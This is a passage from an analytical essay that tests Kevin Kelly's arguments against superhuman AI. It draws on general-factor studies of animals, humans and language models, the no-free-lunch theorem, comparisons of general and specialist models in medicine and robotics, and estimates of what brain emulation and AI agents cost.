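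In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) gathered 555 correlations between tasks and found an average of only 0.185, which they consider "relatively weak support" for general intelligence. This conflicts with the mouse studies less than it seems to. By the formula above, six tasks with a correlation of 0.185 give a general factor that explains 32% of the variance, and mouse researchers report similar figures as evidence for *g*.

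The same arithmetic raises a problem for some human studies. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* used four short tests taken by 76,783 British volunteers, and *g* accounted for 38.9% of the variance. If that figure comes from a weighted average of the kind described here, the average correlation between the tests was no higher than about 0.19. Zoologists call a correlation of that size weak, but the medical researchers treated their factor as a sound measure of general cognition.

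Researchers are still gathering evidence from new species, including the pigeons in Flaim and Blaisdell's *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024). But animal test batteries tend to be narrow. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, notes that a "general" factor may appear simply because every task depends on the same mechanism, such as learning to associate a colour with food.

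### Language models

Burkart and colleagues note that the general factor explains more of the variance when the subjects are more varied. Twenty primate species ranging from lemurs to apes will produce a larger general factor than twenty species from one genus. AI models vary widely because companies release a new generation every few months and older models stay in the data.

The broadest attempt at a single scale for AI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They gave each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

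score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%, and a larger *α* makes the curve steeper. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-5 got a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 got 1.60. On WinoGrande, an easy benchmark that serves as the zero point of the scale, the formula turns those numbers into predicted scores of 93% and 83%.

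Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that AI ability has one dimension, though they say that this is "of course not the case". They found that the assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number accounts for 81% of the variance on average. But some of the misses follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fall short on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data, found a second component that combines strong coding with poor vision and maths, and named it "Claudiness".

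Other researchers have looked for a general factor without assuming one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in the scores of 156 models. Ilić and Gignac also found one in a 2024 study, though they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how they began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and cut them to 591, largely to remove near-duplicates. But an earlier study had split model scores into several factors, including one for language modelling and one for reasoning.

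Krakauer's sample was much smaller. It had complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, coding and graduate-level science. One component explained 90% of the variance. But newer models are better at everything because companies build them to be, and that alone makes scores rise together. When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the component's share fell to 77%.

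| Subjects | Number | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| British volunteers | 76,783 | 4 | 39% |
| Mice | 43 | 6 | 32% |
| Primate species | 62 | 5 | 65% |
| Language models | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Language models | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Language models | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same 19, without the time trend | 19 | 5 | 77% |

The methods differ, so these percentages are only roughly comparable. They don't show that a language model has a more general mind than a person. Much of the gap probably reflects how varied the subjects are, and language models also learn from overlapping collections of text.

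Krakauer argues that the general factor is now declining because companies have begun to specialise. It explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Each figure is based on only seven models. For the period after that, he reports 64%, based on four models and four benchmarks, and acknowledges that this is too little data for a statistical test.

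Krakauer also removes the general factor and examines the correlations that remain. Competition maths and graduate science are still positively correlated, as are school arithmetic and coding, but seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks now have a negative correlation, and the average across all ten is −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another, which would support Kelly's argument. But the negative average isn't evidence of a trade-off, because removing the factor would produce roughly the same average without one. The five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the general factor, so after its removal each model's five leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The two positively correlated clusters may well be real.

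A general factor also misses any weakness that all the models share. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the human hierarchy described above, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on one of them, storing new long-term memories. If every model gets zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything, and the test drops out of the analysis however important the ability is.

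### Is a general factor the metric that Kelly says is missing?

Within a population, a general factor is at least a candidate for a single metric of intelligence. One score predicts fairly well how a person will do on a range of mental tests, and a similar score predicts even better how a language model will do on a range of benchmarks. Kelly's claim that there is "no single metric" was too strong for humans when he wrote it, and it is now too strong for AI. But his premise that intelligence has many dimensions survives, because a factor that explains 40% of the variance in people's scores leaves 60% for everything else, and even the models' scores have second components, such as "Claudiness."

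The general factor, *g*, can't be used to rank very different minds, which is the use Kelly had in mind. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* is a feature of a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. If we tested a thousand pocket calculators of varying quality on addition, division and square roots, those that did well on one task would do well on the others. A single factor would therefore capture nearly all the variance, even though none of the calculators could hold a conversation.

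For the same reason, a person's *g* and a model's score on Krakauer's factor have no common unit. Each describes a position within one group on one set of tests. The choice of tests also matters. Ho and colleagues admit that splitting one of their benchmarks into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, even though the models hadn't changed.

Whatever their cause, the correlations do weaken Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than people. In the earlier example, a machine with a 90% chance of winning on each of ten abilities had only a 35% chance of winning on all of them, but that calculation treated the abilities as independent. If the results instead correlate at 0.8, close to the average Krakauer found between benchmarks, the chance of winning on all ten rises to about 74% (assuming normally distributed scores).

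### A metric for every possible mind

Kelly allowed that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed one in 2007, in a paper called *Universal Intelligence*. They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions.
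- *μ* is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, that responds to those actions and hands out rewards.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could produce.
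- Υ(*π*) is the agent's score.

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. An agent scores well by succeeding in many environments, above all in simple ones. The score doesn't depend on how the agent thinks or how many separate abilities it uses, so a single metric is compatible with a mind of many dimensions.

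Nobody can calculate the score exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms and, more fundamentally, *K* cannot be computed. To prove that a program is the shortest one that produces a given environment, someone would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those keep running without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Researchers can estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments and using approximate values for their complexity.

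The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. If chess takes 20 more bits to describe in one programming language than in another, it gets about a millionth as much weight in the first, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. Choosing a programming language therefore means choosing how to weight different abilities. Once a language is chosen, the formula would rank Kelly's parrot, octopus and blue whale on a single scale, but no one could work out the order for certain.

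## Must a general-purpose mind lose to specialists?

Legg and Hutter's measure rewards a mind that does fairly well at a wide range of tasks. Kelly's second claim is that human minds are not general in this way, and that a machine built to be, which he compares to a Swiss army knife, would lose to specialists.

Kelly pictures a space of all possible intelligences, with human intelligence "stuck in the corner somewhere" rather than at the centre, where people like to imagine themselves with specialised minds arranged around them. He also says that nothing "made or born" can be the best on every dimension.

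The two halves of this claim work against each other. If evolution specialised human thinking for finding food and getting on with neighbours, then people are not specialists in chess, programming or tax law. An all-round machine could be much worse at chess than the best chess program and still beat every human player. Kelly's maxim implies that the all-rounder should lose to the chess program, but not that it will lose to people.

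### Hoel's superorganism

In July 2017 Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who had praised Kelly's essay, turned the trade-off into a general law. Writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, he traced most of Kelly's five claims to a single view of intelligence as adaptation to a niche within the enormous range of possible problems. His "no free lunch principle" is that whatever makes an organism, a brain or a program better in one setting makes it worse in others. If he is right, no kind of mind will ever be best overall, and new kinds will keep appearing as long as evolution continues.

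Hoel's main argument is an analogy with an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to stand more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal known for being hard to kill) and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He thinks such a "superorganism" can be defined but not constructed, and that the same is true of superintelligence. No single network, he writes, plays perfect Go, picks out two matching pixels from the noise on a TV screen, bluffs at poker, factors immense numbers and plans world domination.

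Both lists require first place in everything, but Bostrom's definition requires only that a machine be much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. Humans are nowhere near first at spotting pixels or factoring numbers. A fairer biological question is whether one species can get the better of most others almost anywhere. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura thinks that human civilisation comes reasonably close, since people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to and tardigrades have no way to do the same to people.

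Hoel's evidence from AI was about the programs of the time, and it has aged badly. He described a chart from a talk by Julian Togelius, who studies intelligence by designing programs that play computer games. The chart showed that no program did well across all the games, even though the games were fairly similar. Hoel also saw "implicit proof" of his principle in how hard it was to get a network trained on one task to perform well on another.

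Hoel has since added a note to the essay, granting that single agents now do very well across multiple tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He now expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he has given up the part of his principle that was easiest to test. If every gain in one skill required a loss in another, GPT-5 could not have matched or beaten GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored, as it did. Hoel could reply that the newer model had more effort and money behind it, which is probably true, but his principle, as he states it, has no exception for bigger budgets.

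### What the theorem proves

Hoel borrowed the name of his principle from a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns methods of searching through a finite set of options, where the searcher learns the value of an option only by checking it and never checks the same one twice. A problem is a function *f* that gives each option a value. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two methods A and B, and any number of checks *m*,

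Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, A) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, B),

where *d* is a particular sequence of values that the search might turn up, and Σ means adding up over every possible function *f*. So if all problems count equally, every method has the same chance of producing any given run of results. A method that climbs towards better options does no better on average than one that picks at random, or even one that deliberately heads towards the worst options it can find.

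The smallest interesting case has two options, *a* and *b*, each worth 0 or 1, which makes four possible problems. Suppose the searcher can check only one option.

| Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Result of checking *a* | Result of checking *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A second check would not give either method an advantage, because knowing the value of *a* doesn't help predict *b*. Whatever the searcher finds at *a*, two problems remain possible, and *b* is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. Likewise, a searcher who has checked 19 of 20 options still has two possible problems left, which differ only in the value of the last option. Earlier results don't help predict later ones in such a world, so no method of learning from them can be better than another.

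Now suppose that the second row never happens, so *b* is worth 1 only when *a* is too. Across the three remaining problems, checking *a* first gives an average of 2/3, and checking *b* first gives 1/3. This small amount of structure in the world makes the first method twice as good as the second. It also makes learning possible, since a searcher who finds a 0 at *a* can be sure that *b* is 0 as well.

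The real world has a great deal of structure. Chollet had used the theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered him in December 2017 with an example about coins. A specialist that assumes a coin lands heads 73% of the time always bets on heads. It wins 73% of its bets if it is right about the coin, but only 7% if the coin lands heads 7% of the time. A more general method keeps count and bets on whichever side has come up more often. Its generality loses it a few bets at the start, but after that it wins about 73% of its bets on the first coin and about 93% on the second. On a fair coin, both methods win half the time.

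Yudkowsky's own version uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads after *M* heads and *N* tails as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). He estimates that the rule would reach about three quarters within a dozen flips of the 73% coin, and about 73% within a couple of hundred. But it would never detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person soon spots. So some methods are more general than others on the kinds of problem the world tends to produce, and people are among the more general. He makes the same point about the octopus, which is specialized for living as an octopus. Humans have walked on the Moon, where their ancestors never lived, because enough of what they had learned on Earth still held there.

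Hoel anticipated this objection. He accepts that the theorem counts every possible problem, regardless of how likely each one is, and says he doesn't want to rely on the mathematics directly. His principle therefore rests on the biology and on the programs of 2017.

### Room to improve

A commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out that the theorem does not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The commenter argued that there may be a boundary beyond which improving one ability always worsens another, but that humans could be far inside it.

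Suppose, for example, that a mind's scores for memory and language cannot add up to more than 16. A mind that scores 8 on each is at the limit and can gain a point on one only by losing a point on the other. A human who scores 5 on each is six points below the limit, so a machine could score higher than the human on both without exceeding it. Kelly and Hoel show at most that such a limit exists, but their arguments also require humans to be close to it.

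Kaura thinks the human brain is not close to optimal, partly for physical reasons involving neurons and energy, and partly because of what evolution selected it to do. People evolved to leave descendants in small, intensely social groups, where being likeable sometimes helped more than being right. An engineer who didn't need those social abilities could trade much of them away for others. Kaura also finds human teamwork very wasteful, because members of a research group have much the same mental abilities and must share their findings in slow, vague language. Hoel and Kelly had treated the trade-offs in combining many skills as a reason to doubt general minds. Kaura concludes instead that a machine whose parts communicate better than the members of a committee do could make some easy gains.

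Another of Kaura's arguments is less convincing. Hoel thinks of mental abilities as sliders, coupled so that pushing one up usually pulls others down. Kaura replies that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others, as Spearman noticed. But this doesn't rule out a trade-off. People with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars, although nobody can spend the same pound on both. Differences in wealth hide the trade-off each person faces. The same could be true of brains, and it is very likely true of AI models.

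The example does suggest why trade-offs might not matter much in a contest between a machine and a person. On his podcast, Harris answered Kelly by pointing to a gap in resources. Suppose skill at a task equals the resources spent on it. A specialist that spends 10 units on one task has a skill of 10. A generalist that spreads 10 units over 50 tasks has a skill of 0.2 at each and loses to every specialist. But a generalist with 1,000 units has a skill of 20 at each and beats all 50 specialists at their own tasks. It wins despite a harsh trade-off, in which nothing learned on one task helps with another. Kelly's maxim holds for designs with the same budget.

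Trade-offs might also be temporary for a machine. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person can't do much about it. Kaura suggests that an artificial system could turn its skills on and off to suit the job, but concedes that such a system would be difficult to build.

Hoel also argued that specialists would outcompete any general mind. In 2017 he could point to narrow programs that were replacing people, the generalists of the day. Kaura replies that a capable generalist would be better than people at building specialists and using their results. People might not know which specialists to build against it. This is speculation about a machine that doesn't exist, but Hoel's argument does leave out the possibility that the generalist could use specialists itself.

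### LeCun against Hassabis

The argument resumed in December 2025 between two prominent figures in AI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People "suck" at chess, for example, he said, because the brain lacks the memory to explore all the branching lines of play.

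Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch theorem and agreed that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning. But he said the brain and today's large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

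His argument about Turing machines is too broad. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but nobody thinks it is generally intelligent before someone installs the software. The remark about chess and aeroplanes is better, because it concerns what people have managed to do with limited time and memory, even though humans did not evolve to do aerodynamics.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the case for specialisation at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that under real limits on time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

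This is correct but matters less than it sounds. Suppose a rule takes ten yes-or-no facts and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern to learn. Fewer than one in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than the full list of its 1,024 answers. A mind that can't learn the patternless rules loses little, because there is no reason to want them.

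Goldfeder and colleagues also make more practical arguments. They argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none, though this doesn't rule out a system that only has to do the finite number of things people care about. They also cite negative transfer, where training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity, but they acknowledge that tasks with a common structure can help each other. Their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that one problem. They consider it very unlikely that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would beat a specialist at either task, unless it developed specialised parts inside.

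That exception is a large one. Some language models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this in favour of specialisation, but Kaura could equally count it as a machine switching skills on and off. Either way, the model is still, from the outside, one system that does many things.

Their proposed goal is also awkward for anyone who hopes specialisation will keep machines below human level. They want "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", as well as at useful tasks humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They share Kelly's premise that humans are specialised, but while he concludes that no one entity will do all we do better, they conclude that AI should learn to beat people at whatever it needs to. They do expect this to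 take a variety of models and modules working together, and they reject one architecture for everything.

### General models against specialised ones

Medicine is a fair test of specialists, since companies have trained a number of language models for it. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models and found that general-purpose ones consistently did better than medical ones. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best medical models, the Baichuan series. But specialisation helped small models. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, about the same as Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

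*Medmarks* (2026) includes a more controlled test, which compares medical models with the general models they were built from. Extra medical training improved results on most of the datasets, as Kelly would expect. A newer general model narrowly beat one of the medical models on one set of tasks (0.559 to 0.552) but scored lower on open-ended questions (0.413 to 0.476). So a specialist tends to beat a generalist of the same size and age but can lose to a bigger or newer one, and general models keep improving.

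Robotics seemed more likely to favor specialists, because controlling a body is so unlike writing text. Roboticists were still split in October 2026, when Williams (2026) interviewed them about GPT-6 Astra for *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. This general model had briefly topped the robot benchmark RoboDojo, ahead of models designed for robots. One researcher thought that a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Another doubted that Astra would take over, because it reacted too slowly to sudden changes and was far too large to run on board a robot.

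*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot controllers, reports that by late November general language models held the top two places in the firm's index, ahead of every dedicated robot model. Playground suspects that AI companies had begun training their general models specifically for robots. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, rated 382 points higher than its coding ability would predict, a gap that multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine on Playground's scale.

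If Playground is right, Kelly can fairly say that specialised training won. But it won inside a general model, apparently without the decline in other skills that he and Hoel would predict. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's robot rating rose by 317 points, and its average position on 13 coding benchmarks rose from the 79th percentile to the 86th.

General models are still very uneven at controlling robots. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model practised ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor line. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack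 in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test didn't include specialised robot models or people, so its results can't show whether general models are better or worse than either.

Kelly's trade-off is easiest to see in the cost of using a general model. On the hardest real-robot tasks that Playground tracks, the best language model finishes about one in ten, and each success takes around 30 minutes and costs $115. A small specialised controller can be worth using instead, even if it is less capable, because speed and cost are also dimensions of the trade-off.

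A general system can also leave the details to a specialist. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, tried a similar division of labour on three clinical tasks, and general language models working with specialised medical models did significantly better than either kind alone. Specialists may well remain useful in systems like these, under a generalist's direction.

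## Is human-like thinking too costly to run on silicon?

Kelly's third claim is that cost will limit the emulation of human thinking in any medium other than a brain. This claim is about the material a mind runs on, whereas his case against general-purpose minds was about their design.

### The argument from time and memory

Kelly thinks people who expect superhuman AI lean on the principle of universal computation when they assume that engineers will put human minds into silicon. He replies in six steps, the first of which states the principle:

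1. Given unlimited memory and time, all computation is equivalent.
2. Real computers have limited memory, and in real life time matters.
3. So computing systems on very different platforms are not equivalent in real time.
4. So equivalent thinking needs an equivalent substrate, meaning the physical material that does the computing.
5. So very human-like thought needs very human-like wet tissue.
6. The closer such tissue comes to a real brain, the more cost-efficient it is to make a human.

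He also argues that people think with their whole bodies, so a mind in a very different body would think differently. The nerves of the gut, for example, help guide decisions.

Kelly starts from what he calls the Church-Turing hypothesis of 1950. The Church-Turing thesis dates from 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed definitions of calculation. Kelly may have confused it with Turing's famous paper on whether machines can think, which came out in 1950. Turing imagined a device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. The thesis is that such a machine can compute anything a person could work out by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and time. Nobody can prove this, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea, but the other serious definitions all cover the same calculations.

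Emulation relies on a separate result, which Turing did prove. A single universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it on the tape. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* explains that this makes it possible in principle to emulate a brain, if what brains do is computation.

Neither idea covers speed, so Kelly is right that they don't imply that a silicon brain would be fast. A machine with one tape can simulate a machine with several, but a job of *T* steps may then take about *T*² steps. An exponential slowdown would be far worse, since a job of 100 steps could take 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits, instead of 10,000. Most computer scientists expect realistic computers to be able to simulate one another without an exponential slowdown, though quantum computers are probably the exception.

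The computation needed to model a brain shows no sign of growing exponentially with the brain's size either. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate the arithmetic by multiplying the operations per neuron and per synapse by the number of each. Modeling a brain with twice as many of both takes about twice the arithmetic, though moving the data can require additional resources.

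### Different doesn't mean slower

The argument is weak where it moves from "not equivalent in real time" to "needs the same material". If two machines run at different speeds, either could be the faster one. Suppose an emulator needs 1,000 steps for each step of the original machine but takes each step 10,000 times faster. It finishes in a tenth of the time. A modern laptop can emulate an old handheld games console and run its games faster than the console did.

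A brain might resemble the console, since chips switch much faster than neurons fire. But billions of neurons work at once, which could cancel out the chips' speed advantage. Kelly gives no numbers, so his argument can't show whether it does.

Kelly's comparison with the nine months it takes to make a human leaves out the upbringing. A newborn needs about twenty years of care and schooling before it can do most jobs, and so does every newborn after it. Engineers could copy an emulation along with its skills, so even if the first one were extremely expensive, the cost per worker might be low. Some people also want emulations for purposes that another human wouldn't serve. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons wants them mainly as scientific instruments, so that researchers could try experiments on a realistic brain before performing them on a living one.

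"Human-like thinking" also covers at least three engineering targets:

- copying a brain in detail, so that the copy goes through the same internal states;
- reproducing human-style reasoning, whatever happens underneath;
- matching human results by any means that work.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at various levels of detail. For the three levels that participants in their workshop found most plausible, the estimates were 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations per second, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015). El Capitan, a supercomputer launched in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10^18. That is enough for the lowest estimate, but the middle one would take nearly 6,000 such machines and the highest nearly six million.

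In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as the human brain, without necessarily copying how the brain works. He thought 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Ten of the $10,000 chips he used for comparison could reach 10^15, so the processors for such a machine might have cost about $100,000. He warned that the machine would also need enough memory, that the software might be very hard to create, and that training a system takes far more computing than using it.

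Carlsmith's best guess and the highest of the 2008 figures differ by a factor of ten billion. Both are rough guesses, but the gap shows why the computing power needed to copy a brain is a poor guide to the computing power needed to match its results.

### Copying a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it reproduces a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

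Researchers at Fudan University in China made the closest attempt at human scale in 2024. According to Schons, they modelled all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, the kind of chip that also runs most AI. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of only 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

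The run is some evidence for Kelly, because even a simplified brain ran 120 times slower in silicon than a real one does in tissue. Schons says the main bottleneck in such models is moving data in and out of memory rather than arithmetic. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only about 540 times the memory. Kelly mentioned limits on memory as well as time, and the engineers agree with him about memory.

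Most brain models update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, even when nothing is happening. Some chips, like a brain, compute only when a neuron fires. This could cut the computing about a hundredfold, though the saving shrinks in dense, busy networks. So hardware arranged more like a brain may well be better at emulating one, as Kelly would expect, but it can still be made of dry silicon.

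Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the largest AI clusters could run a human-scale brain model with fairly simple neurons. But their estimate leaves out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so a brain built this way could not form new memories. Nobody yet knows which details a faithful emulation can omit.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, ranks the shortage of data about brains as a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover roughly half of them for a few minutes. Mapping the wiring of a zebrafish larva has recently cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, or $86 billion if the price falls to $1 per neuron by about 2030, as the summary projects.

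The summary also suggests that a whole emulation project would cost the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an insect-sized brain, $1 billion or more for a mouse and $10 billion or more for a human. The human figure looks very low beside an $86 billion wiring map. Still, these are mostly one-time research costs, while Kelly's argument is about running the finished mind. Growing wet tissue would not avoid the research costs for anyone who wanted to copy a particular person's mind, because new tissue doesn't come with that person's wiring.

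Research on flies has gone furthest. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing the video game Beat Saber. "We have not uploaded flies," the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote that the game's virtual player had overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. The map shows how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong or how slow each connection is.

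A rough copy of a brain can still predict experimental results fairly well. A 2024 model of the fly brain gave every neuron the same properties and used one adjustable number to scale all the connections. It got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model didn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of a faithful copy. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The team offered this as a warning to people who build virtual animals. The result also shows, on a small scale, that reproducing an animal's behaviour can be much easier than copying the process that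 generates it.

Simulating a body adds to the computation an emulation needs, but perhaps not by much. Zanichelli and colleagues report arguments that a faithful copy needs its original body, since hormones affect mood and people tune their movements to their own limbs. Others reply that people lose limbs, or receive artificial cochleas, and remain themselves. In any case, software can simulate bodies. Researchers have already built a virtual fly with 65 body segments that walks and grooms itself.

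Schons once found the idea of running a human brain on a computer absurd but now thinks it will probably happen within the next few decades. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date and calls brain simulation a matter of "when, not if". If they are right, cost will delay copying human brains but not prevent it. For now, Kelly's claim about cost holds for copying human brains.

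### Does a machine need to think like a person?

The cost of human-style reasoning is harder to estimate, because people disagree about how closely it has to resemble human thought. Language models can finish a sentence much as a person would, although Schons points out that their architecture differs from the brain's. This is a problem for Kelly's claim that only wet tissue will produce very human-like thought if "human-like" describes the output, but not if it describes the process. GPT-5's ability scores are very uneven and don't resemble any healthy person's.

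In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura concedes to Kelly that humans might always do human reasoning more efficiently than silicon, if we define that reasoning in enough detail, because an exact emulation would have to reproduce all the brain's noise and redundancy. But Kaura doubts that anyone needs an exact copy, and adds that better hardware could make up for the lost efficiency.

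Kaura's more important reply is that a superintelligence could be dangerous without thinking like a human. It would need to predict the world and act on it, and Kaura sees no reason why a silicon system built to solve real problems should be bad at that. Felten had made the same point on the CITP blog, where he wrote that a superintelligence "only needs to outperform us".

This reply grants most of Kelly's claim but denies that it matters. Kelly can hardly object, because he expects large silicon minds to be unlike ours and considers this an advantage. His argument about substrates is therefore about how closely machines will resemble people, and it gives no reason to think they will be less capable. Being unlike us might even make them harder to align.

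### What machine work costs

Cost still matters for a machine that gets human results by a different method. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that companies will automate a job because a machine costs less than a human worker, not because they saw an impressive demonstration.

The best evidence comes from software tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used one of METR's charts to work out what AI agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He found that agents at their most economical cost between 40 cents and $40, compared with $120 for a human engineer on the chart.

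Those rates rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 for the short task and $240 for the long one. Another OpenAI model, o3, reached $350 an hour, almost three times the human rate. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

A later analysis of METR's data, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting*, found much lower costs. Recent models completed tasks near their time horizons for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that percentage had not risen as the models improved. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. According to the analysis, Ord's figures are too high because he divided the largest budget a model could spend on any task by the time horizon. That budget has to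 cover tasks of four hours or more, while the horizon was only about an hour and a half.

The criticism seems right for ordinary tasks. But the 3% covers only successful attempts, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. Ord's steep curves are still a fair guide to the cost of having a model attempt work at the edge of its ability.

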